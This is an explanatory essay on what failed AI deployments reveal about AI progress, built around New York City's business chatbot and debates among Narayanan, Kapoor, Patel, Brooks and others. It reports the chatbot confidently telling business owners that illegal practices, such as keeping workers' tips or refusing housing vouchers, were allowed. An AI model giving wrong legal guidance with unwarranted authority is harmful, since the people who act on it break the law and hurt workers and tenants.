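# AI deployment failures as evidence about AI progress

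## What a failed deployment can be evidence of

A deployment failure occurs when an AI system in real use does harm or misses its purpose, or when its owner withdraws or abandons it. These systems have often done well in tests and demonstrations first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review by a large international group of researchers, calls this mismatch an "evaluation gap": AI systems often perform impressively in controlled settings but less well in real-world conditions. Some people take the failures as a sign that AI progress, meaning improvement over time in what AI systems can do, is overstated, while others see them as the ordinary early troubles of a new technology.

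### The New York City business chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot for people who run or want to start a business. It used Microsoft's Azure AI services, and the city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". Five months later, the nonprofit newsroom The Markup published *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024), an investigation in which reporters asked the bot ordinary questions. Its answers allowed restaurants to refuse cash, employers to take workers' tips, and landlords to turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three are illegal: a 2020 city law bans refusing cash, and the voucher rule has only a minor exception for small buildings where the owner lives. Offenhartz's Associated Press report the following week, *New York City’s AI chatbot* (2024), added that the bot's answers also allowed an employer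 to fire a worker for complaining of sexual harassment and a restaurant to serve cheese that a rat had bitten.

Adams kept the chatbot online. "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done," he said. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reported that his chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the chatbot with the early days of the online map service MapQuest, saying that bad things happened then too and that the maps are now almost perfect. But Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, told Offenhartz that the city was releasing software that was "unproven without oversight", and called the mayor's approach reckless.

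Her complaint was about the officials, but the case could also count against the technology. A language model with Microsoft behind it and a city's own web pages to draw on got basic rules wrong, so perhaps the impressive test scores of such models mean less than they seem to. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the chatbot among several incidents that point to a gap between benchmark performance and real-world outcomes.

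The city added disclaimers, improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the bot would take. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, still called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars, and by 4 February the city had taken it down, as reported in The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Adams had promised the best chatbot system on the globe, and he was wrong about this chatbot. The failure of one product does not settle whether Lewis-Martin's comparison is wrong about the technology.

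### Models, systems, capability and reliability

A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. A system is a model plus the other components that make it usable. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and checks. In New York, the scaffold included whatever connected the model to the city's web pages.

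An agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, with little human direction between steps. The New York chatbot was not an agent by that definition, because it answered questions and left any action to people. Rabanser and colleagues use the word more loosely and count it as one.

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time under favourable conditions. Reliability is how consistently and predictably it does those things, including when conditions vary. The literature uses these terms inconsistently, which causes a good deal of confusion. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real-world settings, defines a model's capabilities as the tasks it can "reliably perform", which combines the two ideas. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defined capabilities as the range of tasks a system can perform and how competently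 it can perform them. An unreliable system is incapable by *CIRCLE*'s definition, but by a narrower definition that leaves out reliability, it may be a capable system with a separate reliability problem, and engineers can then ask whether that problem is shrinking.

The Markup reported that the bot at one point correctly told a reporter that landlords have to accept vouchers. Ten staff members then each asked the same question, and all ten got the wrong answer. The system could give the right answer, at least in the weak sense that it did so (luck is hard to exclude on a yes-or-no question), but nobody could have relied on it.

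If a system succeeds on 70% of its attempts at a task, and each attempt is independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%. Its chance of succeeding all five times is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. One success is enough for a demonstration, but a business that runs the task all day needs something much closer to five out of five. Bengio and colleagues report measurements of the same effect in software work. The best systems they covered succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person just over two hours, but reached an 80% success rate only on tasks that take about 25 minutes.

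Rabanser and colleagues break reliability down further, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields. They ask whether a system behaves the same way when run again under identical conditions (consistency), whether it copes with a reworded request or a faulty tool (robustness), whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right (predictability), and how bad the consequences are when it fails (safety). They argue that all four are independent of raw capability, so a highly capable system can be unreliable and a less capable one can be dependable within its limits. The New York bot did badly on more than one of these measures, because its answers changed when people repeated a question and its wrong answers looked as authoritative as its right ones, so a shopkeeper couldn't tell which to check.

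How much this matters depends on who, if anyone, checks the output before it takes effect. In the same paper, Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. The same model can therefore succeed in one deployment and fail in another.

Deployment means making a system available for its intended use. Diffusion is the slower and larger process of a technology spreading through an economy, including the reorganisation of work that this requires. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, distinguish the two in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They point out that a developer can put a new capability in front of hundreds of millions of people almost at once, yet nearly a year after the "thinking" models appeared in ChatGPT,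 fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day. In their account, before a capability affects society, someone has to build a product, users have to learn it, and organisations and laws may have to change. A project can stall at any of these stages even when nothing is wrong with the model.

### Two questions and three explanations

People arguing about failed deployments tend to confuse what caused the failure with whether that cause is going away. A sceptic who shows that the model lacked some ability hasn't shown that the problem will last, since the next model may have that ability. An enthusiast who replies that models keep improving hasn't established that the model was the problem. If the cause was a company's records or management, a better model may not help.

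A failed deployment has three possible explanations. An **external cause** is something outside the model, such as poor data, missing access, bad management, an unprepared organisation or a badly built scaffold. A **passing limit** is an ability the model lacked when it failed but that later systems of the same general kind acquire. A **lasting limit** is an ability the model lacked and that improving on the current line of methods does not supply.

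Only a lasting limit counts against continued progress. An external cause may delay the benefits of AI for years, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that it will, because they think better capabilities do not remove the barriers to diffusion. Their claim concerns organisations and institutions, and it leaves open how fast the models improve. If a limit proves temporary, the people who said at the time that the system was not up to the job were still right, and anyone who bought it on the strength of a demonstration still lost money. The critics would be wrong only if they assumed that the shortfall would last. Even a lasting limit need not stop progress everywhere. Bengio and colleagues describe present capabilities as "jagged", strong on some tasks and weak on others that look no harder, and a permanent weakness on one task is compatible with rapid gains on another. A lasting limit also would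 not rule out a new method that supplied the missing ability.

Examining a single failed deployment, however thoroughly, cannot establish whether the model hit a temporary limit or a lasting one without a further argument about what the methods will eventually be able to do. In both cases the model could not do the task, and the difference only appears later.

The New York case shows how hard even the first question can be. The correct rule on vouchers was public, since, as Quartz noted, the city's own website lists discrimination by lawful source of income, which includes rental assistance, as illegal since 2008. So the city had the information, though perhaps not on the pages the bot drew on. The bot's answer about tips is more revealing. Futurism's *Mamdani Is Shutting Down NYC's Disastrous AI Chatbot* reports that the bot first reproduced a correct rule, that employers must report their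 employees' tips, and then concluded that an employer may therefore keep a portion. A rule about reporting tips does not settle who may keep them, so the system had retrieved the wrong passage, which better search over the city's pages might have fixed. The conclusion also does not follow from that passage, as a competent clerk reading it would have seen, and this looks like a fault in the model.

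Los Angeles's chief information officer told Offenhartz that the city closely curated the content used by its chatbots, which did not rely on large language models. So New York could have avoided these errors by designing its service differently, which makes the failure partly one of management. But this does not show that the model could do the job New York gave it.

There is almost nothing on the public record about the second question. The Markup's accounts mention new disclaimers and some better answers, but they don't mention anyone rerunning the old questions with a newer model behind the same web pages. The bot stayed up for more than two years. A product may stay bad that long because it has hit a limit of the technology or because nobody upgraded it.

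### A level and a rate

A failed deployment shows that a system with a particular model and scaffold fell short of what the work required in one organisation on one date. A single failure cannot show how fast AI is progressing, because measuring a rate of change requires results from more than one date.

Besides the two-hour level for software tasks, Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of task such systems could handle was doubling roughly every seven months. A firm that gave one of those systems a four-hour job would have seen it fail more often than not. The failure would have been genuine, but it would have been equally consistent with a trend on which systems would succeed at four-hour jobs half the time about seven months later and with a trend that had just stopped.

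A failed deployment also doesn't show how far short the system fell. A system that almost worked and one that was nowhere close are both recorded as abandoned projects, but they suggest very different things about how well the next model will do.

Estimating the rate of AI progress from deployments requires results from at least two dates on the same job, but the job seldom stays the same. As systems improve, organisations give them harder work, so the share of projects that fail could hold steady for years while the systems got much better. Failures may also become rarer because managers have learned which jobs to keep away from AI, and this could be mistaken for progress in the systems.

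Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint about reactions to OpenAI's GPT-5, which disappointed many people when it was released in 2025. They thought it strange that interest in their essay surged afterwards. They predict slow effects on society even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so people should not start agreeing with them because of a disappointing release, or stop because of a breakthrough. They ask how good the evidence for someone's view of where AI is going could have been if one update to one product can change it.

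### How far one failure should move an opinion

Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives this question a precise form. To update an opinion about two rival explanations, multiply the odds held beforehand by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(evidence | missing ability) ÷ P(evidence | external cause)

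The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company pilots an AI system on some kind of work. An observer sees a 50% chance that the model lacks an ability the work needs, and a 50% chance that it is capable and only external causes could make the pilot fail. Projects often fail for mundane reasons, so suppose the pilot has an 80% chance of failing even if the model is capable, and a 95% chance if it lacks an ability.

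When the pilot fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, so the observer's probability that the model lacks the ability rises from 50% to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. The change is small because the observer expected a failure under both explanations. A success would have been much stronger evidence. It had a probability of 0.20 if the model had the ability and 0.05 if it didn't, so it would have cut the probability of a missing ability from 50% to 20%.

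Suppose someone reruns the failed project with a different model but the same data, scaffold and staff, and the failure disappears. This result might have a probability of 0.1 if the original cause was external, since a stronger model can sometimes work around bad records, and 0.6 if the original model lacked an ability. The likelihood ratio is then 6, so an observer who started at even odds would put the probability of a missing ability at 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. That is an increase of 36 percentage points, compared with a change of four from the failure alone.

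The 0.6 is an average over two different cases, and separating them brings in the second question. Divide the observer's 50% for a missing ability into 33% for a passing limit and 17% for a lasting one. Let a newer model of the same kind cure a passing limit with probability 0.9 and a lasting limit never, since that is what "lasting" means. The results are these:

| | Before the rerun | New model cures the failure | New model does not cure it |
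|---|---|---|---|
| External cause | 50% | 14% | 69% |
| Passing limit | 33% | 86% | 5% |
| Lasting limit | 17% | 0% | 26% |

If rerunning the deployment with a newer model fixes the failure, that suggests the old model was at fault and shows that the technology has no lasting limit on that task. If the newer model fails too, a lasting limit becomes somewhat more likely, but the probability of an external cause rises by more. Both increases depend on the generous assumption that the next model nearly always overcomes a temporary limit. Some temporary limits may last several model generations, in which case one failed rerun is weaker evidence than the table suggests.

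Many weak pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence if the failures are independent of each other once the explanation is given. If ten pilots fail independently in this way, multiplying the ratio of 1.19 ten times gives about 5.6, and the observer reaches 85%, roughly where the single controlled comparison took her. But suppose that all ten companies bought the same faulty connection between the model and their records. After the first failure, the other nine are close to certain whichever explanation is true, so the observer should stay near 54%. Similarly, when ten Markup staff members got the same wrong answer about vouchers, their results were good evidence that the bot usually got the question wrong, but little more than a single result as evidence of why. A headline failure rate from hundreds of companies can have the same defect when those companies use the same few models,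 follow the same advice and make the same mistakes.

### Which evidence answers which question

We can use theory to work out what each explanation of a failed deployment predicts, and so which observations would distinguish between them, but theory cannot establish what happened in a given company. The history of other technologies shows whether similar early failures went away and how long that took, but it applies to AI only by analogy. AI's own history is more direct evidence, because we can list the tasks earlier systems failed at and check which ones later systems learned to do.

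Case reports are the natural place to look for causes, if somebody investigated, but they usually stop at the failure or the withdrawal, so they seldom show whether such failures are going away. Company surveys show how common failure is. Their evidence on causes is mostly the opinions of managers who may have their own reasons for preferring one explanation, and a change in the failure rate from one year to the next could come from better models, better management or a different choice of projects. Tests that change only the model give the most direct evidence about causes, and repeating them on successive models begins to show whether failures are going away, for the tasks tested. Following deployed systems over several years best shows whether failures in real use are going away, but it is weaker evidence of why, because the model, the scaffold and the people using the system have usually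 all changed.

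## Complex surroundings, slow adoption or missing ability: the competing explanations

Defenders of a failed AI system often blame its surroundings. The system did well in the demonstration, and the workplace turned out to be messier than anyone had allowed for. This defence, the environment argument, runs as follows:

1. A demonstration or test fixes the conditions in which a system works.
2. Real work contains conditions that nobody has fixed, including rare cases, unwritten rules and systems that change.
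3. Such conditions can make a system fail at a task even when it has the ability the task requires.
4. A system that succeeds in a demonstration and fails at work therefore need not lack any ability.

Complex surroundings can explain a deployment failure, but whether they explain a particular one depends on the facts of the case. The failure might instead have happened because people and organisations take a long time to learn to use any new technology, or because the model can't do the work.

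### Why work differs from a demonstration

Test designers tend to choose tasks they can mark. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor contrast sorting legal requests by area of law, which has clear right answers, with preparing a legal filing, where reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy. Sorting is easy to benchmark, but automating filings would change the profession far more. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor think this reveals very little about whether it could practise law, because the exam rewards recalling and applying memorised information.

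A demonstration can also hide the people who make it work. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, the roboticist describes supermarkets where customers picked up their shopping and left without passing a checkout. According to Brooks, remote workers spent an hour or more on each customer, watching and rewatching video to work out what was in the basket. Visitors would have credited the software with the workers' judgement.

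Brooks puts most weight on rare cases. Chess programs avoided that problem because chess is a closed world where pieces never do anything surprising, so faster computers could search more moves and nobody had to deal with special cases one by one. Roads are an open world where drivers meet blizzards, tumbleweed and flying sheets of styrofoam, and Brooks expects engineers to need decades to discover and fix all such cases.

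Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of what an organisation knows is tacit, so developers can't collect it as text and train a model on it. AI systems may have to learn it separately in each industry, or even in each firm. Small changes to a task can also make AI systems fail. They have learned to outscore people at the video game *Breakout*, but a slight change to the rules, or to a few pixels, can wreck their play, according to *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), a paper that urges AI researchers to learn from neuroscience.

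### Performance and competence

The claim that a system can fail at something it is able to do rests on a distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965 between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when it tries to use that knowledge. The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) applies the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but when psychologists showed them puppet shows, they stared longer at objects that floated without support. Firestone concludes that the babies knew about gravity and that poor motor control had hidden this knowledge.

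He also describes a case in which the ability did seem to be missing. Chimpanzees who grow up among people do not learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because the failure remained after the researchers removed the suspected obstacle, it was safer to conclude that the ability was missing. A company can test a failed deployment the same way, by keeping the model, removing the suspected obstacle and seeing whether the failure goes away.

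The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence without mentioning knowledge, as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They describe several obstacles that can hide it in a language model:

- **An unrelated demand.** Hu and Frank compared two ways of testing grammar. They asked models which of two sentences was better, and they also checked directly which sentence the models treated as more probable. The direct check often gave better results, because it did not require the models to make explicit judgements about grammar.
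- **Too little computation.** An experimental model had to decide whether some glow sticks or some jars were "too big". It favoured the wrong answer after a few rounds of internal processing and the right one after more.
- **Interference.** A small network had learned a general method for a kind of arithmetic, but answers it had memorised earlier still got in the way.

Only some of these obstacles are part of the model's surroundings. A customer can give a model more time to compute, so a time limit set too low is an external cause. But a customer who runs a help desk cannot remove memorised answers from the network. For that customer the model fails, and they cannot use its hidden competence until the developer retrains it.

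Brooks uses the same two words to make nearly the opposite point. As Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) summarises it, a person who can identify a photograph of people playing frisbee in a park also knows a good deal about weather, people and games. A computer that labels the photograph correctly lacks that knowledge, but observers assume it has it. On this view, a deployment can fail because the buyer saw a narrow performance, inferred a broad competence and relied on abilities the system didn't have.

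Firestone and Brooks can both be right, since people may read too much into both failures and successes. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models apply the distinction almost entirely to successes. Vendors of AI products have an incentive to apply it to failures instead.

### A missing input and a bad inference

Millière and Rathkopf describe a case in which language models seem to have failed because they lacked information. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people beat the models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no guidance on the task. When Lampinen put a few examples into the prompt, the models he tested did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

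The New York chatbot's answer about tips showed poor judgement, because the rule it had found and reproduced did not support its conclusion.

Some failures that look like cases of missing information are harder to classify. Epic, a health software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor trace the failure to one of the inputs, which recorded whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In the test data, doctors had written some of those prescriptions to treat the sepsis that the tool was supposed to predict, so the tool was relying on information that does not exist yet when it is used on live patients.

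No hospital could have supplied the missing input, because the tool was meant to warn doctors before they acted. The validation had exaggerated what the tool could do. The environment argument therefore fails in this case, since it depends on the demonstration having shown a real ability.

### The newcomer test

Coping with unfamiliar surroundings is arguably part of intelligence. If so, blaming the surroundings for a failure means admitting that the system lacks something important. People work in the same messy offices and drive on the same roads as these systems, and most of them cope. Brooks observes that drivers deal with surprises by using general abilities that have nothing to do with driving. The paper on neuroscience and AI makes a similar point about a self-driving car that has learned to avoid crates falling off trucks. The car may then treat an empty plastic bag as an obstacle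 to avoid no matter what, because it doesn't understand what a plastic bag is.

One way to deal with this objection is to imagine a capable outsider doing the job with the same information, tools, instructions and permissions as the system. If the outsider would also have failed, the cause was external; otherwise, the system lacked something that the outsider has. A newcomer at the New York help desk who had only the passage about reporting tips would probably have said that the passage didn't answer the question, so under this test the model's answer counts as evidence that the model lacked an ability.

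The comparison is fair only if the system and the human newcomer have the same access. A newcomer can ask the person at the next desk, so either the system needs some way to ask for help or she has to do without it. Lampinen's result shows how much difference a few examples can make. The comparison also needs a realistic standard of human competence. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", or scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of what humans can do. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that accountants at a prestigious firm once prepared his tax return and forgot to include city tax. Where possible, the comparison should use results from real people doing the job.

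The timing of the comparison also matters. A new employee may do badly on her first day and well by the end of the month, once she has picked up the unwritten rules. If a system has had a month of the same experience and still makes the mistakes it made on the first day, the problem is a failure to learn from that experience rather than a lack of information.

### Invention, innovation and diffusion

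Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known advocates of the slow-adoption explanation. They divide the spread of a technology into stages. Invention is developing new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation is developing products that use them. Adoption is when a person, team or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion follows as more of them do. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, creating a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading many law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

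Different constraints limit the speed of each stage. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Car developers used a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. But they needed more than two decades because they couldn't let the cars make millions of mistakes on public roads.

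Safety concerns also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most still used decades-old statistical techniques, partly because simple models are easier to vet. Even when the stakes are low, people change their habits slowly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the electrification of factories, which took decades to bring benefits.

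This account predicts early disappointments, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't blame them entirely on organisations. They call the gap between capability and reliability a major barrier to useful agents. That gap is a property of the systems, so it is a misreading to cite them as showing that nothing is wrong with the models.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan use the diffusion argument against predictions of rapid job losses, including those of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. They are replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts the argument for the economy but not for the risks of AI. They agree that the two cases differ, since an attacker can do harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt anything. This implies that slow adoption should also explain a great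 deal about deployment failures at a hospital or a bank, but very little about the failures of one enthusiastic person working alone.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical response to the original essay, disputes the comparison with electricity. The critic argues that earlier general-purpose technologies gave people better tools for acting on the world, while AI imitates thinking itself, and so doubts that the history of electricity is much of a guide. The critic adds that people who reason from past technologies would have trouble recognising a change larger than any before it. The response also says that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about how much hand-written code AI products need are already out of date, and reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote about 90% of its own code.

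The same critic accepts that institutions may absorb AI slowly, but argues that this "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted". This is a fair objection to inferring from slow adoption that AI is unremarkable. It doesn't undermine the slow-adoption explanation of failed deployments, in which the failures are also evidence about institutions. The critic and the essay largely agree on what a failed project shows about progress.

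### Patel's reply and the skilled immigrant

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) calls talk of slow diffusion "cope", a comforting excuse, because he thinks that outside coding, models lack the abilities they would need to be valuable across the economy. He argues that if models could do what skilled workers do, firms would find them easier to take on than people. A model could read a company's messages and shared files in minutes and pick up whatever the other AI workers had learned. Hiring a person is risky because employers struggle to tell good candidates from bad ones, but a firm could start as many copies of a proven model as it liked. Companies still hire people all the time, and they were not buying AI labour on anything like that scale. Patel put the AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude below what human-level models would earn.

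Patel quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants manage to join an economy immediately. Whatever the answer, Byrnes says, artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be able to do it too. Patel uses AGI to mean roughly a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

The comparison is a version of the newcomer test, but the immigrant and the AI system differ in too many ways besides ability. An immigrant with a work permit can sign a contract and hold a professional licence, and if she does serious damage, her employer can dismiss her and a court can hold her responsible. Offices, training courses, references and employment law are all set up for people like her. An AI system has almost none of this, so a firm might reject it even if it could do the work equally well. "Immediately" is also too strong, since a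 doctor who trained abroad may have to requalify before she can practise.

A remote freelancer would be a better comparison for a model. She never enters the building, she sees only the files the client sends, and an employee checks her work and takes responsibility for it. If a firm gives her a task but won't give it to a model, it is much more likely to be worried about the model's ability. Her legal standing still matters somewhat, because the firm can sue her, but it matters far less here.

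Even with a better comparison, Patel's argument works only against people who think that models already match skilled workers and that slow customers are the only obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think that. Someone can consistently hold that today's models lack important abilities and that organisations would take years to use better ones. Programmers work in text, can test what a model produces and like new tools, so both explanations predict that AI would succeed first in coding, and its success there doesn't show which is right.

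### Continual learning as the missing ability

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), Patel had already named continual learning as the ability he thinks is missing. This means gaining lasting skill from experience on the job without the developer retraining the system. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools with language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and he rated the results five out of ten.

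Patel's experiments are better evidence of a missing ability than his argument about revenue is, because slow adoption explains almost nothing about them. He had no managers to persuade and no procedures to rewrite, and he badly wanted the tools to work. The tasks were also short and consisted entirely of text.

He thinks the problem is that the models don't improve with practice. When he writes an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs are bad, but its suggestions get better after he rewrites them. When the session ends, it loses what it learned about his taste. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next one, who has never touched the instrument. He says nobody will learn to play that way, however good the notes become.

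Claude Code is a more technical example. It condenses a long session into a summary, and Patel found that it would then often undo an improvement he had worked hard on with it, because the summary left out the reason for the change. By the newcomer test, this could be a case of missing information, since a programmer who had read only the summary might make the same mistake. But a colleague who had been there for the whole session would remember the reason. The verdict depends on whether the model is compared to the colleague or the newcomer, and Patel's complaint is that it keeps losing the knowledge a colleague would have kept.

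In his December essay, Patel describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this misses that human workers are valuable because they can learn such tasks from a few remarks and some practice. Nobody would profit from building a separate training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task.

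Patel also cites as evidence the AI companies' spending on large numbers of practice environments, where models rehearse particular skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argues that this would be wasted effort if the companies expected models to learn on the job soon. The inference is weaker than it looks, because Patel accepts that it makes sense to teach common tools once, during training, instead of separately for every customer. A company may also need products to sell this year even if it expects a breakthrough in three years.

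Mowshowitz thinks much of the trouble is that users don't put in enough effort. If a few rewritten paragraphs teach a model Patel's style, Patel could collect such examples and supply them at the start of every session. A programmer could write the reason for an improvement into the code, where the model would see it before changing anything. Mowshowitz admits he doesn't know whether this works yet. He also points out that employers invest heavily in training people, some of whom bring in no profit for years, and that hardly anyone has put comparable work into an AI system.

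If this reply is right, Patel's failures are due more to external causes, because the scaffold was badly built. But somebody has to choose the examples and write the notes, and a human assistant would do much of that herself. A system that learns only when an expert arranges everything it needs is still missing something by the standard of the newcomer test.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply Mowshowitz reprints, raises a more serious objection. He agrees that learning on the job is useful, but thinks general confusion and poor skills as agents were what held models back on most useful tasks. In mid-2025, models could not match what human software engineers did in three hours of autonomous work. People learn little about a job in three hours, so a lack of continual learning can hardly explain the gap. If Patel is right, models should become good at jobs that take a few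 hours as they improve, but remain poor at jobs that depend on months of experience.

Greenblatt also doubts that human learning is different in kind from reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. People seem to notice that something went well or badly and adjust. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but these are differences of degree, and both were shrinking. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thought the lack of continual learning looked like a limitation that would last until someone discovered a trick. His example of such a trick was using reinforcement learning to train models that reason step by step.

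Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, gives even odds that models will have the ability by the end of 2028, because he expects AI systems to speed up AI research first. Patel gives even odds for 2032. In December he disputed the idea that automated researchers will find a solution. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn will work out a problem that human researchers have failed to solve for most of a century.

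Patel saw no obvious way to fit continual learning into the present kind of model, but he expected the AI companies to release an early version within about a year and to need another five to ten years to reach the human level. Whether the lack of continual learning is a passing limit or a lasting limit of current methods depends on whether the companies can solve it by extending what they already do, with longer contexts, better memory and more frequent retraining. If they need a different kind of model, the limit was a lasting one, even if somebody solves the problem by 2032. Patel is therefore consistent in believing that today's methods are missing something fundamental while expecting enormous changes within two decades.

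### Whether the limits belong to the method

Brooks goes further, arguing that more computing power will not deal with the endless special cases of an open world, and that language models "cannot reason at all". He calls the necessary fixes "AI-complete", meaning roughly that fixing how a system handles one special case would take a more capable AI than the fixed system itself. He advises constraining each product and controlling where people use it. If he is right, many deployment failures come from lasting limits, and better versions of the same models will keep failing in the same places.

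Part of Brooks's case is that the models don't do what people do when they reason. Millière and Rathkopf call this pattern of argument "mechanistic chauvinism". A network might learn a method of addition that no human uses, and it would still be able to add if the method worked on new cases. Patel, who is no enthusiast about near-term progress, read the written reasoning of two 2025 models and concluded the opposite, because he saw them break problems down and abandon unproductive lines of thought. Written reasoning doesn't prove how a model reached its answer, but a model may still have reasoned even if its process is unfamiliar.

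The argument about special cases is harder to answer. Brooks says that developers will have to train a system on every rare event unless it has general abilities like those of a human driver. But whether systems will gain such abilities is in dispute. If later models acquire more of them, fewer events will need separate training. Brooks's limit would prove lasting only if successive generations of models kept failing on events they had not met in training.

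### What would count against each explanation

These explanations predict different results when someone changes one thing about a failed deployment:

| Change | If surroundings are to blame | If slow adoption is to blame | If the model cannot learn on the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the missing records, tools and instructions | The failure goes away | Little changes | The failure goes away, then returns as the work shifts |
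| Give a capable newcomer the same job and access | She fails too | She does good work, but the organisation makes little use of it | She improves over the weeks and overtakes the system |
| Give the system to a keen individual who needs nobody's approval | It fails if the same information is missing | It succeeds | It starts well but never improves |

Anyone who blames failed AI deployments on complex surroundings can explain away any failure, because every workplace has some rare case or unwritten rule to point to. To avoid this, they have to say before a project starts which records, permissions and instructions the system needs. If the system gets all of them and still fails at work that newcomers manage, the surroundings no longer excuse the failure. Real failures have mixed causes, so the results will seldom be this clear.

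Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is also hard to refute, since *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes it as "almost tautological" in many readers' minds. They say they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems begin to improve their own capabilities in a self-reinforcing way. They have also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Their critic says that these predictions have already failed or soon will. Even if they have, the slow-adoption explanation could survive, because a hospital can be slow to buy a model that is already excellent at forecasting elections.

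People who blame a missing ability can also protect their view, by naming another ability each time models acquire the last one. Patel expects to do this himself. He predicts that by 2030 models will have made significant progress on continual learning and will earn hundreds of billions of dollars, and that he will then say they still need something else. He defends this as a reasonable response to learning that work involves more than he had thought. It could also be a way of never being wrong, but his dated bets guard against that. He gives even odds that by 2028 an AI system will be able to do his small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent manager could in a week. The system would have to hunt for receipts on different websites and email people who are slow to send invoices, so the bet already includes the kind of complex surroundings usually blamed for failed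 deployments.

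## How other technologies went from demonstration to routine use

People who expect AI's deployment failures to pass often cite the history of technology. Lewis-Martin compared the New York chatbot with MapQuest, and Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with the electrification of factories. Many technologies that people now rely on disappointed their first users, but for different reasons, and some other technologies failed early and never recovered.

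### The Atlantic telegraph cable

Between 1856 and 1858, a group led by the American businessman Cyrus Field tried to lay a telegraph cable from Ireland to Newfoundland. The electrical problem that most worried investors was "retardation", in which a pulse sent into a long undersea cable came out late and stretched. Operators had to signal slowly to keep the pulses apart. In 1855 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, showed that the effect depends on the cable's total resistance multiplied by its total capacitance (its capacity to store charge). Both grow in proportion to length, so retardation grows with the square of the length. A cable across the Atlantic would be about six times as long as an existing one under the Black Sea, so at the same thickness it would have about 36 times the retardation.

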